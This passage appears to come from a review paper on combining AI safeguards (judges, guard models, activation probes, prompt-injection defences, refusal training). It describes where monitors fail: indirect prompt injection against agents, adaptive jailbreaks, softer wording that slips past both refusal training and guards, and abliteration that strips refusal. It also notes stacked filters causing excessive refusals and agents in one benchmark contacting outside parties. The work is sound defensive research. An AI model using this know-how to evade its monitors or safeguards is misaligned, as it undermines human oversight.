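By contrast, a safeguard that does poorly alone can still help in combination. A crude blocklist of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of dangerous actions by itself, but it caught a few that stacks of three judges had missed. Across the four possible trios of judges, the full rule layer caught a total of 86 dangerous actions that the trios had missed, while adding the fourth judge caught only 22. When requests for human review counted as catches, the rule layer caught 31 and the fourth judge 21.

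These results do not establish that the rules and the judges fail independently. Only seven actions got past both the rules and the Opus judge, which is compatible with a true joint miss rate anywhere from 0.5% to 2.6%. The test Yang specified in advance required a pair's odds ratio to lie convincingly between 0.5 and 2, where 1 means no association. None of the four pairings of the rules with a judge passed, and three had too little data to pass even if the odds ratio had been exactly 1.

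The rule layer also had an advantage on much of this data. Its developers had tuned it on one of the three collections of cases and patched it after seeing what it missed in another. On the third collection, it missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions. Yang then tried 558 risky shell commands from another team, and every check missed most of them. On these commands, pairings of the rules with a judge were only about halfway from complete overlap to independence. An interaction of zero measured on familiar cases may therefore not hold for unfamiliar ones.

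### Seven safeguards facing an attacker who adapts

An attacker who knows the defence adapts the prompt to it, so different arms of an experiment no longer receive the same inputs. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* separates three questions that are easy to confuse in this case: whether the same harmful requests get past each safeguard when the attacker targets each one separately, whether two safeguards miss the same prompt, and how often an attacker gets past the combined safeguards.

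The experiment added seven safeguards to Vicuna and attacked them with 100 harmful requests, repeating each search three times. A guard model with 8 billion parameters reduced attack success from 74% to 3%. An aggregator that takes a vote over altered copies of the prompt reduced it to 65%. The other five had no measurable effect against this attack: a filter for unlikely text, a check for odd tokens, two probes that read the model's internal activations, and a system prompt encouraging refusal.

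Safeguards other than the guard model had failure correlations of 0.49 to 0.65. Much of this correlation comes from the requests rather than from a weakness the safeguards share, because some requests succeed easily against Vicuna whichever safeguards are used. Even without safeguards, two runs of the same attack had a correlation of 0.62. Adjusting for how often each request succeeded without safeguards removed 71% of the average association.

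This adjustment is hard to make precisely. On Llama-2, a more resistant model, it removed only 34%. Yang's estimates of how much of the overlap between judges came from difficult cases ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on which other checks defined difficulty and whether requests for review counted as misses.

For the second question, the team sent the same 800 attack prompts to every safeguard, as the correlation formula requires. The text filter and one of the probes had a correlation of 1.00, the highest possible, because neither blocked any prompts. A high correlation can therefore mean that two safeguards are inactive, and comparing each with the undefended model shows whether they are.

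On the third question, the stack of six safeguards without the guard model failed on 57% of requests. The team had predicted 47%, the share of requests that defeated every safeguard when each was tested alone. In four tests of pairs, the combined safeguards also did worse than predicted.

| Stack | Requests that defeated every member separately | Assembled stack attacked | Prediction from multiplying rates |
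|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter + token check | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Two probes | 67% | 75% | 74% |
| Probe + refusal prompt | 67% | 76% | 74% |
| Token check + aggregator | 59% | 66% | 65% |
| Six without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 64% |

The paper attributes the gap between the first two columns to interactions among the safeguards, but random variation between attack runs could explain much of it. Two runs against the undefended model each succeed on 74% of requests, and with a correlation of 0.62, both succeed on about 67%. Counting shared successes would therefore predict that attacks succeed on 67% of requests against a stack of two safeguards that do nothing, when the true rate is 74%. This gap of about 7 points is similar in size to the gaps for the pairs.

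The last column shows what an additive model would predict from each safeguard's overall rate relative to the undefended model. The prediction is within two percentage points of the observed rate for every pair, but somewhat worse than the observed result for the six-member stack, whose 95% interval runs from 51% to 62%. The close match for pairs is little evidence that effects add, because most of these safeguards had an effect close to zero, and such small effects would appear to add on any scale.

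### The same safeguard under a different attack

The guard model was much less effective against a second attack in the same experiment, in which another language model rewrote the request. Attack success was 22% without safeguards and 19% with the guard, so the guard removed only about 13% of successes, compared with 96% under the first attack. In log risk ratios, its effect was −3.2 under the first attack and −0.1 under the second. An average of the two effects would not describe the guard's performance against either attack.

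The refusal prompt, by contrast, had no measurable effect under the first attack but reduced the success rate from 22% to 7% under the second. The second attack had about a thirtieth of the search budget, which might explain why the refusal prompt worked better against it, but not why the guard model did so much worse.

Adaptive attacks can make a safeguard look harmful. On Llama-2, the attacker succeeded on 50% of requests against the aggregator and 15% against the undefended model, a risk ratio above 3. But the search against the aggregator had found prompts that also worked better against the undefended model. When those prompts were used in both conditions, the attacker succeeded on 53% of requests with the aggregator and 42% without it. Most of the apparent harm came from comparing different prompts, so a meta-analysis of adaptive tests has to check whether each paper also tested the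 same prompts with and without the safeguard.

### Agents that read hidden instructions

*DEFENSE COMPOSER* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of paired defences. It covers indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or a file. The agent worked on simulated banking, travel, office and messaging tasks. The team tested 13 defences alone, 27 pairs and 25 larger combinations, running each under attack 240 times. The attacks were fixed in advance and succeeded in 13.3% of runs with no defence.

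Across the 27 pairs, multiplication predicts an average success rate of 4.0%, and the observed average was 4.2%. The prediction was within two percentage points for 17 pairs, but many of those had rates so close to zero that a larger error was hardly possible.

Some of the other pairs were far from the prediction. PromptShield, which filters out suspected injections, reduced attack success to 6.2%, and CommandSans, which deletes text that looks like a command, reduced it to 8.8%. The predicted rate for the two together was about 4.1%, but the observed rate was 9.2%, slightly worse than either defence alone. The 95% interval for this interaction only just includes zero, so chance could explain the gap.

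The best candidate for synergy in the four studies is the combination of Delimiters, which marks where untrusted material begins and ends, and ToolFilter, which limits which tools the agent can use. Alone, Delimiters reduced attack success to 11.2% and ToolFilter reduced it to 4.2%. Without synergy, the pair should have reduced it to about 3.5%, but only one attack in 240 (about 0.4%) succeeded against both. An agent that sees which text is untrusted and also has fewer tools to misuse might well be harder to hijack than we would expect from the separate results.

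Delimiters also did better than predicted when paired with SecInfer (4.6% attack success, against a predicted 10.9%) and with CommandSans (2.1%, against a predicted 7.4%). But all three predictions use the same test of Delimiters alone. If the 11.2% attack success in that test was unusually high, all three pairs would look synergistic. When Chen and colleagues tested Delimiters with ToolFilter on more tasks, the pair's overall attack success rate stayed at 0.4%, but they did not retest either defence alone.

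The gain also disappeared in a larger stack, where adding CommandSans to Delimiters and ToolFilter raised attack success from 0.4% to 3.3%. Chen and colleagues found that CommandSans was deleting the markers that Delimiters had added, and that preserving them reduced attack success to zero. The deletion makes the good result for Delimiters and CommandSans without ToolFilter harder to explain, and more likely to be partly due to chance.

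Fixed attacks also made the pair look stronger than it was. When the team designed attacks for the complete stack, 8.0% succeeded against Delimiters and ToolFilter, and 18.0% of the same attacks succeeded against the undefended agent. The pair let through 44% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, compared with about 3% when the attacks were fixed. A model fitted to the fixed tests could predict new fixed tests accurately and still be badly wrong about how often a determined attacker would succeed.

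### When order matters

An additive model does not account for the order in which safeguards act. Order matters little when each check reads the same text and any of them can block it, but some safeguards change the text before the next one receives it.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* tested two defences that add text to the prompt. A reminder to behave responsibly cut attack success by 18.1% alone, and examples of refusals cut it by 12.1% alone. Together they cut it by 21.9% when the reminder was applied first and by 30.5% when the examples were applied first. Multiplying the fractions of attack success that remain under each defence predicts a cut of 28.0% in either order. Both orders have the same row in the component matrix, so the model's estimated effect must be the same for both, and the difference between them would count as unexplained variation.

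An analyst could add a separate term for the order, but there would rarely be enough data to estimate one for every pair. Here, about two-thirds of the difference came from one attack on GPT-3.5, which succeeded on 78 goals in one order and 22 in the other. A term estimated from the overall averages would therefore imply a general effect of order that the results for individual attacks don't support.

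The reminder's average effect also disappeared when stronger checks followed it. Adding it before Llama Guard and WildGuard left the average cut at 83.7%, the same as without it. If the effects multiplied, the cut would have been 86.7%. The reminder helped against some attacks but made others more successful, and these effects cancelled out in the average.

Chen and colleagues traced one failure to the order in which two defences ran. An agent had to copy the title "Help me" into a file. One defence inserted markers into the title, and CommandSans then deleted "Help" because it resembled an instruction, so the agent wrote only "me". When CommandSans ran first, it left the short title alone and the agent copied it correctly. The study's main experiment tested each combination in only one order, so some of the interactions calculated from its pairs could be due to order.

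### False refusals and broken tasks

Stacking also affects responses to harmless prompts, and these effects departed further from additivity. The seven-member stack in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* refused 83% of one set of harmless prompts and all but two of a second set of 400. Multiplying the shares that each safeguard let through, and counting the undefended model's own refusals once, predicts that the stack would refuse 92% of the second set, leaving about 32 prompts answered instead of two.

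The guard model added few unwanted refusals to the stack. It refused 26% of the first set when tested alone, but removing it from the stack lowered the refusal rate only from 83% to 82%, because the other safeguards already refused nearly everything it would have blocked. The guard was also the only safeguard with a large effect on the main attack. An additive model would overstate how many unwanted refusals result from keeping it in this stack.

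*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* tested stacks of guards on two newer models with 250 harmless prompts. A pair of input guards refused 1.2% of the prompts, larger stacks refused between 7.2% and 8.0%, and the undefended models refused none. Most users could tolerate those rates, so stacking need not produce the extreme refusals of the seven-member stack. The paper does not report the same test for each guard alone, so we can't tell whether the refusals add.

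Agents can also fail without refusing. Chen and colleagues tested four defences on an agent that completed 80% of its ordinary tasks when undefended. With any one defence, it completed between 57.5% and 72.5%. If each defence had the same proportional effect in combination as it did alone, the agent would complete about 40% of tasks with all four. It completed 5%, or two out of 40. The team traced 30 of the 38 failures to interactions between defences. Only six matched a failure that one defence had caused by itself.

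Much of this interaction came from how the defences were connected. One discarded information about where text came from, which another needed later. Preserving that information raised task completion from 5% to 35%, close to the additive prediction. The result also depended on the model running the agent. The original stack completed 5% of tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 47.5% with Qwen-Max and 50% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A large interaction may therefore reflect one software setup more than the defences themselves.

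No fixed attack succeeded against this four-defence stack, so an analysis of attack success alone would rank it among the best. However, the stack left the agent barely able to work, which also made it hard to misuse. The attack success rate stayed at zero when the team repaired the connection between the defences, so some of the protection came from the defences themselves. But 8.0% of attacks designed for the complete stack succeeded, the same rate as for the much less disruptive pair of Delimiters and ToolFilter. A useful meta-analysis would need to estimate effects on attacks and on ordinary tasks together.

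### What an additive model would report

When a pair of checks has three equally weighted studies (one of each check alone, and one of the second added behind the first), the additive model estimates the second check's effect as the midpoint, on the log scale, between its measured effect alone and its measured effect behind the first. The table shows the result for five of the pairs. Effects are expressed as the share of otherwise successful attacks, or dangerous actions, that the second check lets through.

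| First check, then second check | Study | Second check alone | Second check behind the first | Additive estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer, Opus judge | Yang | 10.5% | 9.3% | 9.9% |
| Haiku judge, Opus judge | Yang | 10.5% | 49% | 23% |
| Llama Guard, WildGuard (averages) | *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* | 29% | 49% | 38% |
| Delimiters, ToolFilter | Chen and colleagues | 32% | 4% | 11% |
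| PromptShield, CommandSans | Chen and colleagues | 66% | 147% | 98% |

For the rule layer and the Opus judge, the single estimate is close to both measurements. For the two judges, it is more than twice the Opus judge's miss rate alone and less than half its miss rate behind the Haiku judge. The model would predict that the two judges together miss 2.4% of dangerous actions, but they missed 5.2%.

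For Llama Guard and WildGuard, the problem lies mainly in the averages, and using the results for each attack would remove most of it. ToolFilter would appear about three times as protective as it was alone. CommandSans would appear to do almost nothing, although it stopped about a third of successful attacks when used by itself. (Its 147% behind PromptShield means that more attacks succeeded after it was added.)

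Additivity is therefore best supported for a layer of fixed rules combined with a language-model judge, on the kinds of cases both were built to handle. The agent experiments offer little support for extending this to any two checks with different mechanisms. Pairs that combined a text defence with a limit or check on the agent's actions had a predicted average attack success of 1.6% and an observed average of 1.7%. For pairs that only changed or filtered text, the predicted average was 6.8% and the observed average was 7.1%. The predictions were close on average for both groups, but both included pairs for which they were far off. An analyst could reasonably start with an interaction term for any two language-model judges, but for most other pairs would have to find a study that tested them together.

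## Can refusal training be treated as one more component?

Refusal training is difficult to treat as one more component because nobody can switch off one part of a finished model's training the way an operator can switch off a filter and leave the rest of the system unchanged. The paired tests described so far avoided this problem because they added external checks to models that were already trained. The component matrix codes refusal training as 1 or 0, like any other safeguard, but the training coded as 1 differs between developers and between versions of one developer's model.

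### What training changes for the checks behind it

A filter that reads only the user's request receives the same text regardless of the model. Refusal training does change the text that a filter on the answers receives, because a trained model writes refusals where an untrained one would have written instructions. Training also changes the model's internal activations, which is a further problem for monitors that read them.

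In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes of this kind to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with an updated public version without changing the probes. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost exactly as well as before, so the usual benchmark score would barely have changed. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned a model themselves, safety-oriented training changed the probe's error rates more than the same amount of general training did.

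Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target in all nine cases from the first set of updates. The need for this reset complicates a meta-analysis, because "refusal training + monitor" could mean a monitor fitted to the trained model, one carried over from an earlier version, or one carried over and then reset. All three have the same row in matrix C, so an analyst could easily report an interaction between training and monitoring that recalibration would have removed.

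### The missing "off" condition

Nearly every model in the safeguard literature already has refusal training. Nearly every comparison therefore includes it in both arms, so its effect cancels out and can't be estimated. Estimating it requires a study with an arm that lacks refusal training, and every available way to create that arm changes something besides refusal.

A base model, which has only been trained to predict text, differs the most from a finished model. EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the card for a set of such models, warns that they often fall into repetition and do not follow user instructions. A base model will fail to answer many harmful requests simply because it is bad at answering requests. Comparing it with a finished model therefore mixes the effect of instruction training, which makes attacks more likely to succeed, with the effect of refusal training, which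 makes them less likely to succeed.

A "helpful-only" model, which its developer trains to follow instructions but gives no harmlessness training, is a better comparison. Developers rarely share these models with outside researchers. The comparison also depends on the grading. If the grader counts only detailed answers as harmful, a model with harmlessness training that complies vaguely will look as though it had refused.

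Outside researchers can instead remove refusal from a finished open model, a procedure called abliteration. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), a study of the downsides of safety training in different languages, uses abliterated versions of four large models as stand-ins for unaligned ones. Abliteration alters the weights so that the model can no longer represent one direction in its activations, which earlier research had linked to refusal. The paper describes most of the model's capabilities as intact afterwards, but other behaviour may have changed.

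*ToolAlignBench* (2026) shows that abliteration can change behaviour other than refusal. It gave AI agents routine tasks involving documents that suggested wrongdoing by an organisation, and recorded how often the agents contacted someone outside it. Abliteration cut that rate from 43.4% to 6.9% in a Gemma model and from 27.5% to 0.3% in a Mistral model, but raised it slightly in a Llama model, from 17.5% to 18.4%. An analyst who compared these models with their abliterated versions to estimate the effect of refusal would also capture these other changes, which are hard to predict and differ between model families.

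### One study with an "off" arm

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few papers to report a helpful-only arm alongside external safeguards. The researchers work at Anthropic and so had access to a helpful-only model. They invited outside testers to attack a version of Claude protected by an input classifier and an output classifier, then replayed a random tenth of those attacks against four versions of the system. An attack counted as successful if the answer had at least half the detail of a helpful-only model's answer.

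| Arm | Attack success | Ratio to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% | |
| With harmlessness training | about 14% | 0.88 |
| With training and input classifier | 2% | 0.14 |
| With training and both classifiers | 0.5% | 0.25 |

These figures show harmlessness training doing very little against the testers' prompts, but those prompts are a poor test of its effect on ordinary harmful requests. The testers had written them to get past a trained model and two classifiers, often by rewording questions until they looked innocent. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this rewording is also why only 16% succeeded with no safeguards at all, since many of the altered questions no longer asked for the information the grader was looking for.

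Each arm adds one safeguard to the arm before it, so the ratio of 0.14 combines the input classifier's own effect with any interaction between the classifier and harmlessness training. The monitor tested only behind a filter has the same problem. The team would have needed to test the classifier on a helpful-only model to separate the two, and they report no such arm.

Their second evaluation also had no arm with a classifier but without refusal training. It used automated jailbreaks aimed at chemical-weapons questions and discarded any that failed against a helpful-only model, so the success rate without safeguards was close to 100% by construction. Of the remaining jailbreaks, 86% still worked against the refusal-trained model, and adding improved classifiers reduced this to below 5%.

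### Requests that the model answers

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, studied how monitors interact with refusal training without a test arm that had refusal training turned off. A monitor adds nothing when it flags a request that the model would have refused anyway. So Karne sorted 647 harmful requests by whether the model answered them, and measured each monitor's recall (the share of harmful requests it flags) separately in the two groups.

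The requests came from three public benchmarks. Karne had a language model write each one at three levels of explicitness (indirect, direct and blunt) without changing the intent. The main target was Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google. It had eight tries at each request, and a request counted as answered if any try gave harmful help. The seven monitors were four text classifiers, two activation probes and Latent Guard, which compares the model's internal state with its typical states on harmful and harmless prompts. Each monitor had a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts.

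With direct wording, Gemma answered 71 of the 647 requests, or 11%. Llama Guard 3 flagged 77% of all the requests but only 35% of those Gemma answered, so about 46 got past both the refusal training and the guard. If Llama Guard had flagged 77% of the answered requests too, only about 16 (71 × 0.23) would have got past both.

| Monitor | Flagged, all 647 requests | Flagged, the 71 answered | Expected past both | Observed past both |
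|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 77% | 35% | 16 | 46 |
| Qwen3Guard | 89% | 69% | 8 | 22 |
| WildGuard | 88% | 73% | 9 | 19 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 74% | 39% | 18 | 43 |
| Linear probe | 79% | 35% | 15 | 46 |
| Attention probe | 94% | 68% | 4 | 23 |
| Latent Guard | 72% | 28% | 20 | 51 |

For every monitor, between two and about five times as many requests got through as independence predicts. For Llama Guard the interaction is log(0.65/0.23), or +1.04, and the failure correlation between the guard and the model's own training is 0.35. That is almost the same as the median of 0.34 that Yang found for pairs of language-model judges. (The expected numbers assume that an untrained Gemma would have answered all 647 requests. That is probably not far wrong, but without an "off" arm nobody can check it.)

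Wording explains much of the overlap. Gemma answered 12 of the requests when they were blunt and 340 when they were indirect, while Llama Guard's flag rate fell from 94% to 15%. In a paper that used all three wordings in equal numbers, 161 of the 1,941 prompts would get past both Gemma and Llama Guard if the two acted independently, but the actual number would be about 379. Assuming independence within each wording and adding the three predictions gives 306. So about two-thirds of the apparent interaction would come from mixing wordings, and its size would change with the mix.

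Karne also looked for a cause in the models' internal activations. Gemma's internal signal of harmfulness was weaker when the same request had softer wording, and so was Qwen3Guard's. Karne then shifted Qwen3Guard's activations in the direction that separates blunt wording from indirect wording, without changing the text. The guard's flag rate on the indirect requests that Gemma answers rose from 26% to 100%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. The test covered only one guard and one kind of intervention, but it supports the idea that the model and the guard both treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. Severity could also explain the gap, if Gemma answers the milder requests and the guards flag the more severe ones. Karne found the gap in all eight harm categories, so severity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, although requests within a category can still differ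 in severity.

### A second monitor, or a better one

A second monitor didn't help much with the requests that mattered most, the 344 that Gemma refused when they were blunt but answered in a softer version. The best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153 of them. Adding WildGuard cut this to 108, but the pair flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. When Karne loosened gpt-oss-safeguard's threshold to match that rate, it missed only 116 on its own. When the pair was limited to flagging 1% of harmless prompts, it missed 163. At that limit, none of the 21 possible pairs beat the best single monitor when a flag from either member counted, and all seven monitors together missed 184. Averaging two monitors' scores worked better for one pair, which missed 133.

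Karne attributes this to monitors missing the same kind of requests, but the stricter thresholds seem to matter more. Under the shared 1% limit, no pair missed more than 13% above the number that independence predicts. Even if WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard had been independent, together they would have missed 149 requests, barely fewer than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. Restricting the test to 344 difficult requests also hides some of the overlap.

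Retraining the monitor worked much better. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests in all three wordings, and tested it on indirect versions of other requests that Gemma answers. Recall rose from 0.24 to 0.98, but the guard also flagged 16% of harmless prompts with indirect wording. Adding harmless prompts in all three wordings to the training data reduced that to 1.1%, and recall was still 0.89. The remaining problem was that the retrained guard flagged 9.4% of harmless prompts that contain a violent-sounding word, up from 0.4% for the original guard.

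A table of components would probably list both versions of this guard as "Qwen3Guard", but behind the same trained model, one lets through 76% of the indirect requests that the model answers and the other lets through 11%.

### Attacks that training misses and filters catch

Filters catch some harmful prompts that get past refusal training. Xin and colleagues tested filters on jailbreaks such as TAP and Adaptive, which reportedly succeed more than 90% of the time against trained models. The filters detected most of them easily, and in most cases fewer than 5% of attacks got through overall. ReNeLLM, which disguises the meaning of a request, got past some filters more often.

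This is roughly what one would expect if an attacker optimised the prompt against the model alone. That process doesn't reward hiding harmful content from a separate classifier, which may therefore flag the prompt easily. Karne's indirect requests are the opposite case, because softer wording weakens the signal that both safeguards use. The interaction between refusal training and a filter therefore depends heavily on the prompts. If most studies test jailbreaks, the two safeguards would appear to complement each other well, perhaps better than they do when people make harmful requests politely.

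### Training-time measures that complement each other

Researchers can run a proper "off" arm for a training-time safeguard if they train the models themselves. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance*, using 6.9-billion-parameter models and two measures meant to keep them from helping with biological weapons. The first, data filtering, removed documents about the relevant biology before training began. The second, circuit breaking, trained the finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material.

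Neither measure is refusal training. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the work, points out that a model with no knowledge of bomb-making can't give much help with it, even if it never refuses. But the experiment has all four arms needed to calculate an interaction. The model card lists each arm's score on 868 multiple-choice questions, where guessing would give 25%.

| Arm | Correct answers | Points above chance |
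|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | 42.97% | 17.97 |
| Data filtering | 35.37% | 10.37 |
| Circuit breaking | 29.49% | 4.49 |
| Both | 25.00% | 0 |

Filtering lowered the score by 7.60 percentage points and circuit breaking by 13.48. If these effects simply added, the combination would score 21.89%, which is below chance. The observed 25.00% therefore looks like antagonism of about 3 points, but only because random guessing still gets a quarter of the questions right. If each measure instead removes a fixed share of the score above chance, the combination should score 27.6%. The observed score is lower, which looks like synergy. But with 868 questions, random variation could easily produce a gap of 2.6 points. The safest reading is that the two measures together removed everything this test can detect, and that the test cannot show whether they interact.

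On a second version of the test, in which the model does not see the answer choices side by side, filtering alone lowered the score to 24.44%. That left nothing for circuit breaking to remove, and the score with both was 26.12%.

The better evidence that filtering and circuit breaking complement each other comes from different kinds of attack. Filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on biology texts, while circuit breaking failed quickly even under further training unrelated to biology. But filtered models could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and circuit breaking prevented that. Suppose half of all attacks retrain the model and half supply the information, and that each measure stops one kind completely and the other not at all. Either measure alone would halve attack success, and both together would reduce it to zero,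 whereas multiplying their separate effects would predict a quarter of the original rate. That is a very strong synergy, but it would disappear against attackers who use both methods at once. O'Brien and colleagues tried such a combined attack, and none of their models withstood it.

These results may not carry over to refusal. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that data filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as a willingness to comply. They tested two small models from another team, one of them trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain into compliance, but much easier to jailbreak with a prompt full of examples.

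### What the contrasts can estimate

Refusal training has no single effect for a meta-analysis to estimate. If an untrained Gemma would have answered all of Karne's requests, training cut the share answered to 2% for blunt wording, 11% for direct wording and 53% for indirect wording. The corresponding figure for Claude was about 88% for the disguised prompts of Anthropic's testers.

A monitor's effect when paired with a particular trained model is much easier to estimate. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested one fixed model with and without an external filter called Jev. The model answered 527 of 720 harmful prompts without the filter and 17 with it, a log risk ratio of −3.4. That ratio includes any interaction with the model's training, which a developer running the same model would want. But it gives little information about the size of the interaction, because Jev blocked 698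 of the prompts before they reached the model, which could then have answered at most 22. The model answered 73% of all the prompts without the filter, so independence predicts about 16 answers, close to the 17 observed.

The same guard can have a different effect behind another model. Karne repeated the experiment with Qwen3-32B, which answered 114 of the direct requests where Gemma had answered 71. Llama Guard reads only the request, so its verdicts did not change. But it missed about 48% (calculated from Karne's published ratios) of the requests that Qwen answered, compared with 65% of those that Gemma answered. An analyst who pooled the two results would get an average over these models, and the difference would become part of the between-study variance. If enough papers test the same model, the analyst can instead estimate a separate monitor effect for that model.

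Guard benchmarks usually report recall on a list of harmful prompts, whether or not any model would have answered them. Entering that figure as "monitor against no safeguards" assumes a model with no refusal training that answers every prompt. On Karne's direct requests, Llama Guard's miss rate is 23% in the benchmark and 65% when it runs behind Gemma. An additive model that weighted the two rates equally would estimate 39%, which overstates the benchmark miss rate and greatly understates the rate for a developer who runs Gemma.

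Only developers who have a helpful-only version of the same model can therefore estimate the effect of refusal training itself, and only for that version and the attacks they choose to run. Everyone else can compare trained models from two developers, but the difference will include everything else the developers did differently.

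## Are published safety evaluations comparable enough to pool?

Pooling contrasts from different papers depends on transitivity, the assumption that lets us compare doctors and nurses through dietitians. Transitivity requires every comparison in the network to have a similar mix of effect modifiers, the features of a study that change how well a treatment works.

Chaimani and colleagues explain the requirement by imagining a single trial that assigns patients at random among all the treatments. In one example, a chemotherapy regimen suits only patients with stage II cancer, two others suit only stage I patients, and a fourth suits both. No such trial could include all four, so the fourth regimen cannot be used to compare the others indirectly. Some AI safeguards also could not be tested together in one trial. Outside researchers can test a probe only on open models, because it needs the model's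 internal activations, while a commercial provider's built-in filter protects only that provider's closed model.

Transitivity can fail even when safeguards do not interact. Suppose a filter and a monitor miss attacks independently, but both do worse against clever attacks than against crude ones. These invented figures give the share of otherwise successful attacks that get through.

| Attacks | Filter | Monitor | Both |
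|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Clever | 90% | 80% | 72% |

The monitor is better than the filter against both kinds of attack. But if every filter paper used crude attacks and every monitor paper used clever ones, the analyst would see 50% for the filter and 80% for the monitor, and would rank the filter first. The additive model would predict 40% for the pair. A later paper's test of the pair would give 20% if it used crude attacks, which would look like synergy, or 72% if it used clever ones, which would look like antagonism.

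Medical networks often fall short of the requirement too. *An empirical study on 209 networks of treatments* (Spineli, 2024) scored how much the trials behind different comparisons differed, from 0 (alike) to 1. At the stricter of two thresholds, every network assessed showed signs of intransitivity. That threshold is below 0.001 when the outcome is death, so nearly any difference would exceed it, but few networks passed at the looser one either. Reviewers also tend to check transitivity with statistical tests, which cannot establish it. *Low awareness of the transitivity assumption in complex networks of interventions* (Spineli, Kalyvas and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 721 network meta-analyses. Of those published after a 2015 reporting guideline, 54% assessed transitivity statistically and 11% by reasoning about the trials.

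Kaczorowski, Donath and colleagues (2026) report in *Digital and hybrid interventions for subacute and chronic low back pain* that component models have no established test for disagreement between direct and indirect evidence. They pooled 45 trials and excluded another because its effect was so large that they suspected intransitivity. They may have been right, but excluding a trial for its result rather than its design can make the remaining evidence look more consistent than it is.

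### One try or many

"Attack success rate" can mean the share of attempts that succeed, or the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 15 succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%. Two papers could therefore report 10% and 79% for the same model and attack.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this mismatch within a single published comparison, which reported 89% success for a new attack and 31% for an established one. The comparison counted the new attack as successful if any of 392 answers to a request succeeded, but it judged the established attack on a single answer. With 392 independent tries, even a 1% chance per try gives at least one success 98% of the time.

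Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain requests, without a jailbreak, to a version of Llama 2. With 50 tries per request at a high randomness setting, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study using the same model and requests reported 31% success with one try of each plain request, and 88% with about 50 tries using the best of 17 jailbreaks. The graders differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but much of that jailbreak's apparent effect may have come from repetition.

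The two definitions of success give different effect sizes even when results are compared only within each paper. A filter that halves the chance of success per attempt, from 10% to 5%, reduces the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts from 79% to 54%. The log risk ratio is −0.69 per attempt and −0.39 over 15 attempts.

An analyst also can't convert one definition into the other with a formula. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* reports that plain requests succeeded for 23% of goals with five tries and 37% with 80. If tries were independent and had the same chance of success for every goal, the rate with 80 tries would have been 98%. Some requests almost never work and others work at once, so the conversion needs results for each request. Chouldechova and colleagues report that papers often define the success rate ambiguously and that the code accompanying those papers often omits the calculation.

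### Graders create interactions

Suppose a grader recognises a share *t* of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones. If the true success rate in an arm is α, the expected reported rate is

$$t\alpha+f(1-\alpha).$$

A grader with *t* = 90% and *f* = 10% can make two independent safeguards seem to interfere with each other. If each safeguard stops three-quarters of attacks, and 40% of attacks succeed with no safeguards, the true success rates are 10% with either one and 2.5% with both. The paper would report 42% with none, 18% with either one and 12% with both. Multiplying the reported ratios predicts 7.7% for the pair, well below the reported 12%. False alarms keep the reported rate at 10% or more in every arm, which distorts the results most for the most effective bundles.

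The floor also depends on what is being graded. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the grader is 80% accurate on each, but the reported rates are 46% and 60% because the grader makes a different mix of errors on each system. A safeguard that changes the style of a model's answers could shift the mix in the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a jailbreak paper in which changing the grader reversed the ranking of two models. A rule-based grader gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT grader gave 64% and 36%.

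*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic graders with 6,642 human labels. When the sample contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the graders did only slightly better than chance on average. But the humans labelled only answers that another grader had flagged as harmful, and they agreed with that grader on only 1,437 of them. The sample therefore leaves out most plain refusals, which are easy to grade, so accuracy over all answers would be much higher.

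The result matters most for attacks that make many attempts. One of the attacks in the audit makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would almost certainly record at least one false success in a run that long.

Other studies differ on how serious the problem is. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) had two models grade about 3,150 answers in ten languages. GPT-4o labelled 13% unsafe and Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 15%. But similar totals can hide disagreement about individual answers, and *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlations between graders' verdicts on the same answers. It reports results for its new defence under several graders, a practice other papers could easily copy.

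In *MultiBreak* (2026), two newer graders, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, differed by about 30% on attack success for two of the target models. Karne used the same two models as monitors. If a team used one model both to block answers and to grade them, it would report almost no successful attacks, because the model would already have blocked nearly everything it would flag.

### Requests, attackers and targets

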